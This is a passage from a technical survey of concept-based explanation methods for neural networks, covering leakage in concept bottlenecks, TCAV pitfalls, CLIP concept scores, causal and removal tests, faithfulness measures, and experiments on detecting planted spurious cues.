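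This is hard to calculate with many concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, found that the stability of their measure depended on the classifier they used to estimate it, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) takes a simpler approach. It starts with the concepts least related to the label and trains one classifier on their true values and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier predicts the label better, the predicted values must contain extra information. Savannah could leak if the network slightly raised several concept values whenever it detected grass.

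Rounding each value to 0 or 1 would stop the leak in the example with zebras and tigers. But Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that binary values can leak too. For example, a network could mark some tigers as having hooves, and the pattern of errors would help identify them. To address this, they use the labels when training the concept predictor and arrange the concepts in a hierarchy, which they say significantly reduces leakage.

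*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a different fix. Ordinary training requires the unit's value to predict the concept. The paper's "minimal" model also requires the concept to predict the value. "Striped" can't predict both 0.9 and 0.8, so training would push the two values together.

Preventing leakage can make a model less accurate if its list of concepts is incomplete. For example, a model that has to recognise reptiles will struggle if the list omits "scales". Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that such gaps are normal, and that some leakage is benign as long as correcting the concepts still improves the label prediction. He therefore suggests a training method that also minimises the label loss when all the concepts are set to their true values.

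This is a good argument for tolerating leakage when accuracy is the goal, but it doesn't make the explanations more trustworthy. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leaked information may include spurious cues, but sets the problem aside because neural networks generally learn such cues. That is the main problem for someone who wants to know whether "zebra" depended on savannah, because a model that can use information outside its named concepts can use the background without the explanation showing it.

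### Accurate labels from meaningless concepts

Labelling concepts in thousands of images is expensive, so many recent methods add a bottleneck to a network that has already been trained. They leave its weights fixed, learn directions in its activations to serve as concepts, and train a new label predictor on the resulting concept scores. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, report that random directions, which have no meaning, can give competitive accuracy.

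A small example shows why. Take a layer with two activations, 3 and 1, and two arbitrary "concepts":

concept 1 = first activation + 2 × second = 5

concept 2 = 3 × first activation − second = 8

The label predictor can recover the activations, since (5 + 2 × 8)/7 = 3 and (3 × 5 − 8)/7 = 1. It therefore has all the information the original network had, and naming the two concepts "stripes" and "hooves" would not change its accuracy. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible in a simplified setting, where the activations vary in only m independent directions and there are at least m random concepts. Real layers often have far fewer such directions than activations, so a modest number of concepts may be enough. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the concepts match their names.

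They also identify two reasons why even non-random concepts may not match their names. First, if the concept examples come from a different collection than the images the model has to label, a direction that works on the examples may fail on those images. They suggest training a classifier to tell the two collections apart; the easier this is, the greater the risk. Second, a vision-language model may supply wrong concept labels. Random errors tend to cancel out, but consistent ones, such as always marking "clouds" when there is sky, teach the bottleneck the wrong concept.

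### Concepts that CLIP detects in images without them

Concept values often come from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. The value for "beak", for example, is the similarity between CLIP's representations of the image and the word. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) checked whether these values depend on the concept being visible. They compared images of one class, some showing a particular part and some not, with images of a second class that never has that part.

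For birds, the average score was 15.58 when the part was visible, 15.61 when it wasn't, and 12.73 for the second class. The score seemed to depend on the kind of bird and hardly at all on whether the part was visible. Images without the part scored higher in half of the comparisons for birds, as would be expected from guessing, and in 40% of those for monuments and for ImageNet objects. The images without the part were more often close-ups, which may have raised their scores, so the test probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is.

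Their remedy, CHILI, breaks the score down into contributions from the network's components. It gives more weight to components whose activity overlaps with the concept's outline in a set of annotated images. On ImageNet, this raised the AUC for detecting a visible part from 0.495 to 0.596, where guessing gives 0.5. For birds, it rose from 0.485 to 0.533. The accuracy of a bottleneck built on these scores fell by less than one percentage point, but the concept values remain unreliable.

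In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) avoid choosing concepts that CLIP may not be able to detect. They train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and name each feature it learns after the closest match among 20,000 common English words. A linear classifier then predicts the label from the named features. With a ResNet50 version of CLIP, this classifier reached 72.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.3% for one trained directly on the activations.

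The names can still be misleading. When the model mislabelled a photograph of a lagoon as "natural lake", the most influential concept was "canoeing", although nobody in the picture was canoeing. Rao and colleagues suggest that pictures of canoeing usually show lakes, so the feature may have come to respond to lakes as well. Doubtful concepts also contributed to correct labels. When the model recognised an American football field, its top concepts included "soccer" and "districts".

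"Canoeing" appeared again in a version of Waterbirds where every training image had a matching background. Rao and colleagues limited the classifier to five concepts per class. For waterbirds, these were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". The last two suggested that the model was using the background. When the researchers removed every concept that didn't describe a bird, without retraining the model, overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%, and accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%.

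In this case, the bottleneck made a wrong reason visible and easy to remove. But the edited model still recognised 91.4% of waterbirds on water, about 20 percentage points more than on land. This may be because the features named "gull" and "ducks" also respond to water. If so, removing concepts by name would leave part of the shortcut in place.

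## When does a concept's score show that the model uses the concept?

Features named "gull" and "ducks" may respond partly to water, and a CAV can also capture more than its name suggests. The person who collects the example pictures chooses the name, but the CAV's direction depends on everything that distinguishes those pictures from the random ones.

### A perfect score for stripes in a network that ignores them

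In an invented example, a layer has two activations, the first measuring stripes and the second savannah. A developer wants to check whether a zebra classifier relies on stripes, and collects pictures of striped animals, most photographed on savannah. Compared with random pictures, these pictures average 0.8 higher on the first activation and 0.6 higher on the second. A linear classifier whose weight vector points from the random pictures' average to the striped pictures' average gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6), which already has length 1.

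Suppose the network's "zebra" score is simply the second activation, so stripes have no effect on it. The gradient is then (0, 1) for every photograph, and the sensitivity to "stripes" is

S(x) = 0 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6

Every photograph counts as positive, so the TCAV score is 1. The developer concludes that the network recognises zebras by their stripes, but the network would miss a zebra in a stable.

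The significance test wouldn't catch this mistake. It repeats the calculation with different random pictures but the same striped ones, so savannah stays in the CAV every time. The CAV may also do well on held-out pictures, because they come from the same collection and have the same backgrounds.

ICS doesn't solve the problem either. The cosine between the CAV and the gradient is 0.6, so for a photograph with a predicted probability of 0.98, the simplified formula gives 0.36 × 0.48, or about 0.17, and stripes would seem to contribute 17 percentage points to the prediction. ICS attributes a large effect to the wrong concept here, whereas TCAV exaggerated a tiny effect of the right concept in the example with the coloured bars.

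A better comparison set would fix this example. If the developer replaces the random pictures with unstriped animals on savannah, the two sets differ only in stripes, so the CAV becomes (1, 0) and the sensitivity falls to 0. The TCAV score is also 0. A score of 0 usually means that a concept counts against the class, so the developer has to look at the sensitivities themselves. The developer must also already suspect the savannah to choose this comparison set.

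A TCAV score can also wrongly suggest that a good network uses "savannah", and someone might then retrain it. If most of the pictures for "savannah" contain zebras, the concept's CAV might be (0.6, 0.8). A network that uses only stripes has the gradient (1, 0), so its sensitivity to "savannah" is 0.6 and the concept's TCAV score is again 1.

### Backgrounds in concept directions

Concept directions learned from real photographs pick up backgrounds. In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested more than 50 concepts in seven networks. They used Net2Vec, which learns a linear classifier much as TCAV does but applies it to each location in the activations. This produces a rough outline of where the concept appears in the image. They scored each outline by dividing the area it shared with the true outline by the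 total area the two covered.

The researchers cut the objects out of test photographs and pasted them onto ten kinds of background, such as fields, roads and indoor scenes. They compared the scores on each kind of background with the average over arbitrary backgrounds. On indoor scenes, the score rose by 8.4% for cats and fell by 19.1% for cows. On fields, it rose by 8.8% for cows and fell by 1.9% for cats.

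Some backgrounds are harder than others. Machinery lowered the scores for most concepts, probably because of its busy texture. But general difficulty can't explain why the same indoor scenes raised the scores for cats and lowered them for cows. The most likely reason is that the directions for these animals also responded to the animals' usual surroundings.

Schwalbe and colleagues single out roads as a safety concern for automated driving, because a system might miss an animal crossing the road. But the effect on roads was often small. For red foxes, the score on roads was only 2.4% below average with a variant of the method that averages directions learned from single images.

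They also trained new concept directions on pictures with random backgrounds. These directions differed considerably from the originals and worked better on unfamiliar backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. One altered copy of each picture was enough. If a direction still does badly on some backgrounds after this training, the network itself may encode the concept together with its surroundings.

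This is good evidence that concept directions can encode the background, but it isn't a direct test of TCAV. The researchers measured outlines rather than a concept's effect on a class score, and they leave open whether these biases cause the networks to make errors.

### Directions that move several concepts at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, examined the same problem in language models. They used a set of grammar rules to generate sentences with four known concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain, such as news or science. This let them control how often two concepts occurred together in the 382,459 training sentences. In one version, sentences about science were usually positive.

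They trained linear probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activations of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. How well the probes' outputs matched the concepts stayed about the same until the correlation between the two concepts reached 0.5, then fell. The probes still did better than the autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9. One type of autoencoder, trained on the differences between pairs of sentences, remained steady even when the two concepts always occurred together.

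Judged by correlations alone, most autoencoder features looked clean. A typical feature responded to only one concept, although each concept was usually spread over about ten features. The researchers then tested what the features did. They took the feature that best matched a concept, set it to five times its highest normal value, and used probes on the model's final layer to measure how every concept changed. For each feature, they calculated

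selectivity = size of the change in the intended concept / total size of the changes in unrelated concepts

The average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation in the training sentences. The unrelated changes therefore added up to more than the intended change, although each one could still be smaller than the intended change. They appeared even when the correlation was only 0.1, so balanced training examples would not have prevented them.

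The effects of two features also added up almost exactly when the researchers changed both at once. This doesn't prove that the features are independent, because the effects of two steps along slanted directions such as (0.8, 0.6) also add up, even though each step changes both stripes and savannah.

The experiment matters for TCAV because a step along a CAV may also change several concepts, and you can't tell from the score which of them changed the output. But Mueller and colleagues took much larger steps and used sentences far simpler than ordinary text, so the side effects may not be the same size in other settings.

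### Altered example pictures

The dependence on example pictures also makes concept scores open to manipulation. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, changed a concept's pictures slightly while leaving the network alone. For each picture x, they searched for a small change δ that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − μ‖

Here h gives the activations and μ is their average over another set of pictures. Each colour value could change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

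One attack altered pictures of corgis to bring them closer to the average for honeycomb textures. The corgi concept then appeared important for the class "honeycomb" at every layer tested. Another attack altered pictures of stripes to bring them closer to the average of unrelated images, and stripes no longer appeared to matter for "zebra". Stripe pictures altered using one network also worked against two others with different designs, so an attacker may not need access to the network being examined.

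The attacks worked better for some concepts and layers than for others. They also require someone to tamper with the concept pictures, which an auditor can prevent by collecting their own pictures instead of accepting a ready-made set from the network's developer.

### Different examples, different explanations

Explanations can change without tampering. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used two standard collections of labelled images, ADE20K and Pascal, to explain the same network, a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

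One simple method predicts the network's output from people's labels for the concepts in each image. With the ADE20K dataset, the main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With the Pascal dataset, they were plaything and road. For "cornfield", dogs were among the most important concepts with Pascal but not with ADE20K.

A second method, NetDissect, names each neuron after the concept whose location best matches where the neuron is active. Of the 123 neurons the researchers compared, 60 got very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal.

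For TCAV, they made CAVs for 32 concepts from each collection. The CAVs detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 for ADE20K and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine between the two CAVs for the same concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The two CAVs for "rock", for example, were almost exactly at right angles. A class score could easily rise along one and fall along the other, so a CAV's accuracy is not enough to show that it represents its concept properly.

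The researchers suspect that the differences come from the contents of the two collections. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. The researchers recommend using concept pictures that resemble the network's training data. This makes sense for picture quality and subject matter, but it could worsen the zebra problem. If stripes and savannah usually occur together in the training data, concept pictures that resemble that data will combine the two in the CAV. A better set would resemble the training data in style but show stripes equally often on every background.

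Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, measured how far concept rankings shift between the same two collections. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranks shifted by an average of 0.41 with TCAV and 0.19 with their own method, which gives less importance to concepts that are hard to detect or missing from the images. The average shift was also 0.41 with a method based on human concept labels, so more accurate concept detection would not be enough to make explanations stable.

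A stable ranking can still be wrong, since a method that always returned the same list would have a shift of 0. Piratla and colleagues also report that their rankings were closer than TCAV's to rankings based on human labels. This is encouraging, but the human-label rankings changed a lot between collections, so they are an imperfect standard.

Their paper also explains why a long list of candidate concepts can be misleading. Suppose one concept has a true importance of 1 and the others have none, but noise gives each irrelevant concept a random score with a standard deviation of 1. Each irrelevant concept then has an 84% chance of scoring below 1. With ten of them, the chance that the important concept scores highest is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, and with 50 it is about 0.02%. Shrinking the scores of uncertain concepts towards zero reduces this risk.

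### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet" suggests that the network first recognises the toilet and then uses it to recognise the room. To check whether this was plausible, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well networks recognise concepts with how well they recognise classes. They used average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that show something above images that don't, and adjusted it for how common each concept or class is.

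For one widely used set of concepts, the median score was 7.6%, compared with 37.5% for the scenes that those concepts are used to explain. For bird attributes, it was 2.3%, compared with 65.9% for the species. In each of ten randomly chosen scenes, at least one of the five most important concepts was harder to recognise than the scene itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder to recognise: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

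They argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easier to recognise than the class. This seems too strict, because a network could combine weak evidence of a toilet, a shower and a bathtub into a fairly reliable prediction of "bathroom", even if it recognised none of them well. But a screen door at 9.6% is a doubtful reason for a much more reliable prediction, and it may have a high score only because screen doors often appear in bathrooms.

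### How many concepts people can use

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether people could use concept explanations, some of which draw on more than 1,000 concepts. They recruited 125 online participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. One group saw ten example images for each class instead of an explanation. The other groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. They marked which concepts appeared in each photograph and saw how their choices changed the scores for four classes. Everyone then guessed which class the network had chosen.

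| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, accuracy is how often a participant's choices gave the highest score to the class the network predicted. Guessing would give 25%. With longer explanations, participants took more time and missed more of the concepts, but their accuracy hardly changed. Concepts also had little advantage over example images, given how much the results varied between participants.

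When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. The researchers therefore recommend an upper limit of 32. This limit is based partly on preference, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer list. The study used only photographs for which the explanation, applied to the correct concept labels, gave the same answer as the network, so it doesn't show whether people would notice a wrong explanation.

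### Changing the concept itself

A more direct test changes the concept in the input and measures what happens to the output. In 2019, Goyal and colleagues defined the causal concept effect as

CaCE = E[f(x) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(C = 0)]

Here f(x) is the network's output for a class, and E is the average over inputs. do(C = 1) means making the concept present, and do(C = 0) means making it absent. Everything else about the input should stay the same.

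This differs from comparing photographs that happen to show the concept with photographs that don't. In the earlier invented collection of 1,000 zebras and 1,000 horses, 95% of the zebras and 5% of the horses stand on savannah. A network that follows the background rule, outputting 1 for savannah and 0 otherwise, would average 0.95 on the zebras and 0.05 on the horses, so stripes would seem to add 0.90.

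Someone could measure the causal effect of stripes by making two versions of each of the 2,000 photographs, one where every animal has stripes and one where none does, without changing the backgrounds. Half of the photographs show savannah in both versions, so the average output is 0.5 for each version and the causal effect of stripes is 0. Editing the backgrounds instead gives an effect of 1 for savannah.

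The test assumes that people can change one concept and nothing else. Goyal and colleagues could do this easily with coloured bars, but photographs are harder to edit. The researchers also tried a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and regenerate images, to produce versions of an image with and without a concept. If an autoencoder learns from photographs in which striped animals usually stand on grass, it may add grass whenever it adds stripes. The measured causal effect would then have the same fault as the CAV (0.8, 0.6).

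Effects can also cancel out in an average. If adding grass raises the "zebra" score by 0.3 in half the photographs and lowers it by 0.3 in the others, the average change is 0, even though the network uses grass in every photograph. Looking at the individual differences as well helps to detect such effects.

Text is often easier to edit by hand. In 2022, Abraham and colleagues released CEBaB, a collection of short restaurant reviews that people had edited to change the opinion about one aspect of the meal: food, service, ambience or noise. An editor might change "The pasta was superb, but we waited an hour" to "The pasta was bland, but we waited an hour". The difference between a sentiment model's outputs for the two versions shows the effect of the opinion about food in that review.

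CEBaB's main purpose is to test explanation methods. Suppose the edit lowers a model's predicted rating from 3.4 stars to 2.1, a change of −1.3. A concept method that estimated the effect of food at −0.4 would be off by 0.9. Repeating this comparison for many pairs shows how well the method's estimates match the model's behavior. With TCAV on ordinary photographs, there is usually no measured effect to compare the scores with.

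The result still depends on how the editors rewrite the text. A rewritten sentence may be longer or angrier than the original, and the model's prediction may change because of that rather than the opinion about food. All four aspects are also sensible reasons for a rating, so a method that estimates their effects accurately could still miss a spurious concept that nobody edited.

### Removing the concept from the activations

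Researchers can also remove a concept from the activations instead of the input, which avoids the need to edit photographs or text. This was the approach of *Amnesic Probing*. The simplest version subtracts the part of the activations that lies along the concept's direction:

a′ = a − (a · v)v

Here a is the list of activations and v is a direction of length 1. The rest of the network then processes a′, and the change in its output is the estimated effect of the concept.

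The result is only as good as the direction. In the network that uses only savannah, suppose a photograph has the activations (3, 2), so its "zebra" score is 2. Removing the entangled "stripes" direction (0.8, 0.6) gives

a · v = 3 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.6

a′ = (3, 2) − 3.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.12, −0.16)

The score falls from 2 to −0.16, so stripes seem essential. Removing the correct direction, (1, 0), would give (0, 2) and leave the score unchanged. Removal therefore leads to the same error as TCAV, although it looks like a more direct experiment.

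Real networks can also encode a concept in several directions. After researchers remove one direction, a new classifier may still find stripes in the remaining activations. They can keep training classifiers and removing directions until no linear classifier succeeds, but each round may remove more of the other concepts. Even then, the rest of the network might detect stripes from a pattern that a linear classifier misses.

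Kumar and Ahuja, in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, raise two further objections. Setting a concept to zero may not fully remove it and may alter other concepts. It can also produce activations that no real input would, a problem ICS shares. The network's output for these may be weak evidence of its normal behaviour. In the example above, the altered photograph has a savannah value of −0.16, which is below the zero that would mean no savannah. Comparing the result with the removal of random directions can show how much of the change comes from general damage, but not whether the concept's direction was entangled with other concepts.

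Removal can also miss a concept that the network uses. For example, a network might output "zebra" if it detects either stripes or savannah. For a zebra on savannah, removing either concept alone doesn't change the output because the other is enough. Yet the network would also label a photograph of empty savannah "zebra". Editing the photograph has the same weakness, so both tests should include inputs that show only one of the concepts, or remove the two together.

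### Measuring faithfulness in 2026

Because they consider removal unreliable, Kumar and Ahuja proposed a different test in 2026. Their measure, SURF, checks whether the numbers in an explanation can reproduce the network's output. It works on the last layer, where the network calculates each class score as a weighted sum. For each class, SURF calculates

reconstructed score = Σ (importance of concept × amount of concept in the input)

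It then compares the reconstructed scores with the network's own scores across all classes. It also converts both sets of scores to probabilities and calculates

error = ½ Σ |p − p̂|

Here p is the network's probability for a class and p̂ is the reconstructed probability. The error is 0 if the two match for every class and 1 if no class has a nonzero probability in both. If the network gives "zebra" 0.9 and "horse" 0.1, and the explanation gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the error is 0.3, even though "zebra" has the higher probability in both.

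To check the measure, the researchers tested it on explanations whose quality they already knew. The error in SURF's probabilities was 0 for the perfect explanation, which consisted of the last layer's own weights. The error rose to 0.862 when they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, and to 0.883 when they replaced the concept directions as well.

Two older measures failed this check. One gave a perfect result even when the importance scores were random, because it never used them. The other was based on the completeness score of Yeh and colleagues. In its original form, it reproduced the network's top label for only 9% of images when given the perfect explanation, but for 97.6% when given random directions.

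Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods of concept discovery on a ResNet50 that recognises about 100 kinds of object. Four were sparse autoencoders, CRAFT, Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP, and Grobrügge and colleagues' HU-MCD. The other three were ICE, which, like CRAFT, uses matrix factorisation; CDISCO, which uses a related technique; and MCD, which represents each concept by several directions. Each method had five concepts per class.

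| Method | Same top label as the network | Error in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 99.2% | 0.195 |
| HU-MCD | 99.7% | 0.384 |
| MCD | 99.4% | 0.426 |
| ICE | 98.9% | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 90.6% | 0.878 |
| ConceptSHAP | 6.3% | 0.882 |
| CDISCO | 0.2% | 0.932 |

Most of the methods usually reproduced the network's label but matched its probabilities much less closely. Adding more concepts often didn't help. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved consistently, and their gains soon levelled off.

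The researchers conclude that none of the methods is faithful, but their test puts some at a greater disadvantage than others. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class, while SURF also applies those concepts to images of other classes. SURF also treats importance scores as weights. CRAFT's Sobol indices are shares of variance and have no sign, so some of its error may come from using them as weights, which they weren't designed to be. CRAFT's explanations could still be useful for a single class, as they were in the user study with huskies and wolves.

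SURF doesn't check whether the concepts are named correctly either. In the network that uses only savannah, suppose an explanation labels the direction (0.8, 0.6) "stripes" and the direction (−0.6, 0.8) "outline". If their importance scores are 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum equals the savannah activation for every photograph. SURF would report no error, even though the explanation gives "stripes" a large role and never mentions savannah.

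Checking a concept's name requires testing whether the concept's value responds to the right part of the input. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for photographs of the retina. It divides a photograph into small regions, masks different combinations of them, and records how much each concept's value changes. It then trains a second model to predict these changes from which regions were masked, giving more weight to altered images that remain close to the original.

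They applied this to lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc. The concept values came from MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the photographs. To measure faithfulness, they checked whether masking more of the relevant area changed the concept's value more. They also added dates and logos to the images to see whether the explanations stayed the same.

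Neither source was better on every measure. MedSAM's explanations located the relevant areas more accurately, and the second model accounted for about 85% of the variation in its concept values. That figure measures how predictable the changes were, so it could be high even if a concept responded to the wrong area. The vision-language model did better on faithfulness for blood vessels and was more stable with some of the added marks.

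Mollapour and colleagues use the word "faithfulness" for the link between the image and the concept, while Kumar and Ahuja use it for the link between the concept and the output. An explanation of a diagnosis needs both links. The retina study had no diagnostic classifier, so it can show whether a "lesion" value responds to lesions, but not whether a diagnosis would depend on that value.

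## Do concept explanations uncover wrong reasons that nobody suspected?

TCAV scores and edited photographs can test only a concept that someone already suspects. To find out whether explanations also expose unsuspected concepts, researchers add a false cue to the training data, confirm that the network relies on it, and check whether an explanation would reveal the cue to a person who doesn't know about it.

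### Planting a hospital tag

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a finished network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and isn't told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the images. To create such networks, the researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. For example, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of children before puberty in the training data. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background.

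A network may ignore a planted cue, so the researchers directly measured how much each network relied on it. They took images that lacked the cue and that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and calculated the fraction that the network now assigned to the cue's class. If 90 out of 100 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty" when the tag is added, the score is 0.9. They called a network "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for a cue, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class.

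They then compared explanations of the two kinds of network in three situations:

- For a known cue, they checked whether the spurious network's explanation pointed to the cue when the image contained it.
- For an unknown cue, they explained images without the cue and checked whether the two networks' explanations differed. If they look alike, a user has no reason to worry.
- For false alarms, they checked whether the normal network's explanation also pointed to the cue, although that network ignores it.

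### What the explanations revealed

The researchers tested four kinds of heat map, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. On tagged hand X-rays, the spurious network's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag, while the normal network's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61. For dogs, the spurious network's maps scored 0.71 to 0.88 and the normal network's scored 0.73 to 0.81, so the second range fell within the first. A bright tag on a heat map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag.

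On images without the tag, three of the four methods gave different maps for the two networks, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that heat maps don't expose an unknown tag. That seems right, because a real user has only one network and can't make the comparison, and the map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

TCAV distinguished the two networks when the researchers tested the tag or the stripes by name, but it had trouble with the blurred background even when they tested it by name. When they left the cue out and compared only the scores for the ordinary medical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the networks. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but a user looking at them would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

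TCAV also seemed less prone to false alarms than the heat maps, although the experiment with coloured bars showed that it can still produce them.

A third type of explanation ranks the training images by their influence on the result for one test image. When the test image contained the cue, the spurious network had more top-ranked training images that also contained it. Again, the user has to know which test image to choose.

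The test for unknown cues assumes that the user sees only images without the cue. That is realistic for someone who has a finished network but not its training data. An engineer with the training data could look through the pre-puberty X-rays and notice the tags without any explanation method, although she might well miss a slight blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect unknown cues and suggests, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

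### Two hundred people and a faulty dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Shown to participants | Normal network, no warning | Normal network, warning | Spurious network, no warning | Spurious network, warning |
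|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the spurious network. Heat maps and TCAV scores made people without a warning more cautious, as their median rating for the spurious network was 3 rather than 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a team might still release a network with that rating.

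The warning alone didn't help. Warned participants who saw only predictions gave the spurious network a median rating of 4 and the normal one a 3, the reverse of the correct order. This also suggests that a one-point difference between medians can be partly due to chance.

### A list of 168 suspects

The results are much better when the cue is on a long list of concepts, even if nobody has singled it out. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) describes a method called CCE, which starts from a mistake and looks for the concepts that someone would have to add or remove to correct it.

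They first made CAVs for 170 general concepts, including objects, settings, textures and image qualities such as blurriness. They kept the 168 whose classifiers were right at least 70% of the time on new pictures. For a mislabelled image x with correct label y, CCE then searches for the weights w that minimise

loss(y, g(h(x) + Σ wᵢvᵢ)) + α‖w‖₁ + β‖w‖₂

As before, h(x) stands for the activations and g for the rest of the network. Each vᵢ is a CAV, scaled so that one unit equals the largest amount of the concept found in its example pictures. The first term is small when the changed activations lead to the correct label. The other two terms keep the changes few and small.

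The method also limits each weight to a realistic range, so it can't add a concept that the image already shows or remove one that is absent. For example, if every dog in a network's training images was in snow and the network labels a dog on a lawn "bear", CCE might correct the label by adding 0.7 units of snow. Snow would then rank at or near the top of the explanation.

Abid and colleagues tested this with 20 networks, each trained on 750 images to recognise cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants. In each network's training images, one class always appeared with a particular concept, such as dogs with snow or cats with keyboards. For each network, they took 50 images that lacked the concept and that the network had misclassified, then checked whether the explanations ranked the planted concept among the top three, a number small enough for people to use comfortably.

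| Method | Planted concept in the top three |
|---|---|
| CCE | 95% |
| CCE, testing one concept at a time | 91% |
| CoCoX, an earlier counterfactual method | 73% |
| Three concepts chosen at random | 2% |
| Sensitivity, as used in TCAV | 0.3% |

For dogs in snow, CCE found the concept every time. Its worst results were for dogs on grass (70%) and dogs on sand (76%). Changing several concepts at once mattered most for dogs with chairs, where CCE found the chair in 98% of the images and the version that changes one concept at a time found it in 36%. Sensitivity did very badly, but Abid and colleagues note that TCAV combines it over many images and doesn't use it to explain individual images.

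The researchers also ran CCE on a control network without a planted cue. In 17 of the 20 scenarios, the scenario's concept never ranked in the top three. But "water" ranked there for 66% of the bird images, and "horse" for 50% of the dog images. These could be false alarms, or the network could have linked birds with water before the experiment, since the researchers retrained only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet.

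A concept in the top three did not necessarily cause the mistake. With the planted link between birds and sand, the network mislabelled 22% of the birds on sand and 34% of the birds without it, so about two thirds of the mistakes on birds without sand might have happened anyway. CCE still listed sand for 96% of the mistakes, perhaps because adding sand raises the "bird" score whatever caused the error. CCE is therefore more useful for finding out what the network has learned than for explaining a mistake on a single image.

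### When the list is incomplete

Abid and colleagues repeated the experiment after deleting the planted concept from the list. For dogs with beds, the top five concepts became sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle and headboard, which is a strong hint. For dogs in snow, they were mountain, car, dog, minibike and headlight. The researchers consider nearly all such lists useful hints, but few people would guess snow from concepts such as minibike and headlight.

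CCE handled weaker correlations better. In most scenarios, it still found the concept when only about 20% of the class's training images contained it, which is more realistic than a perfect correlation.

The researchers also applied CCE to a network that identified 114 skin conditions with 20% accuracy. Its training data for allergic contact dermatitis included 259 images of the lightest skin tones but only 24 of the darkest. For 23 of 24 images of this condition on dark skin that the network misclassified, CCE listed dark skin among the three concepts whose removal would most help correct the prediction. This fits the imbalance in the data, but the researchers had themselves added dark skin to the list of concepts CCE could choose from. Some explanations also included irrelevant concepts such as "water" and "ashcan", which a user would have to recognise and ignore.

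In another test, a network trained to detect a collapsed lung from frontal chest X-rays received side (lateral) views from a different hospital. CCE ranked "lateral view" as the most harmful concept in all 150 mistakes. This was plausible, and a cardiologist would expect such a network to have trouble with side views. However, all 150 images were side views, so a method that always ranked "lateral view" first would have had the same perfect score.

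### Why the two experiments gave different answers

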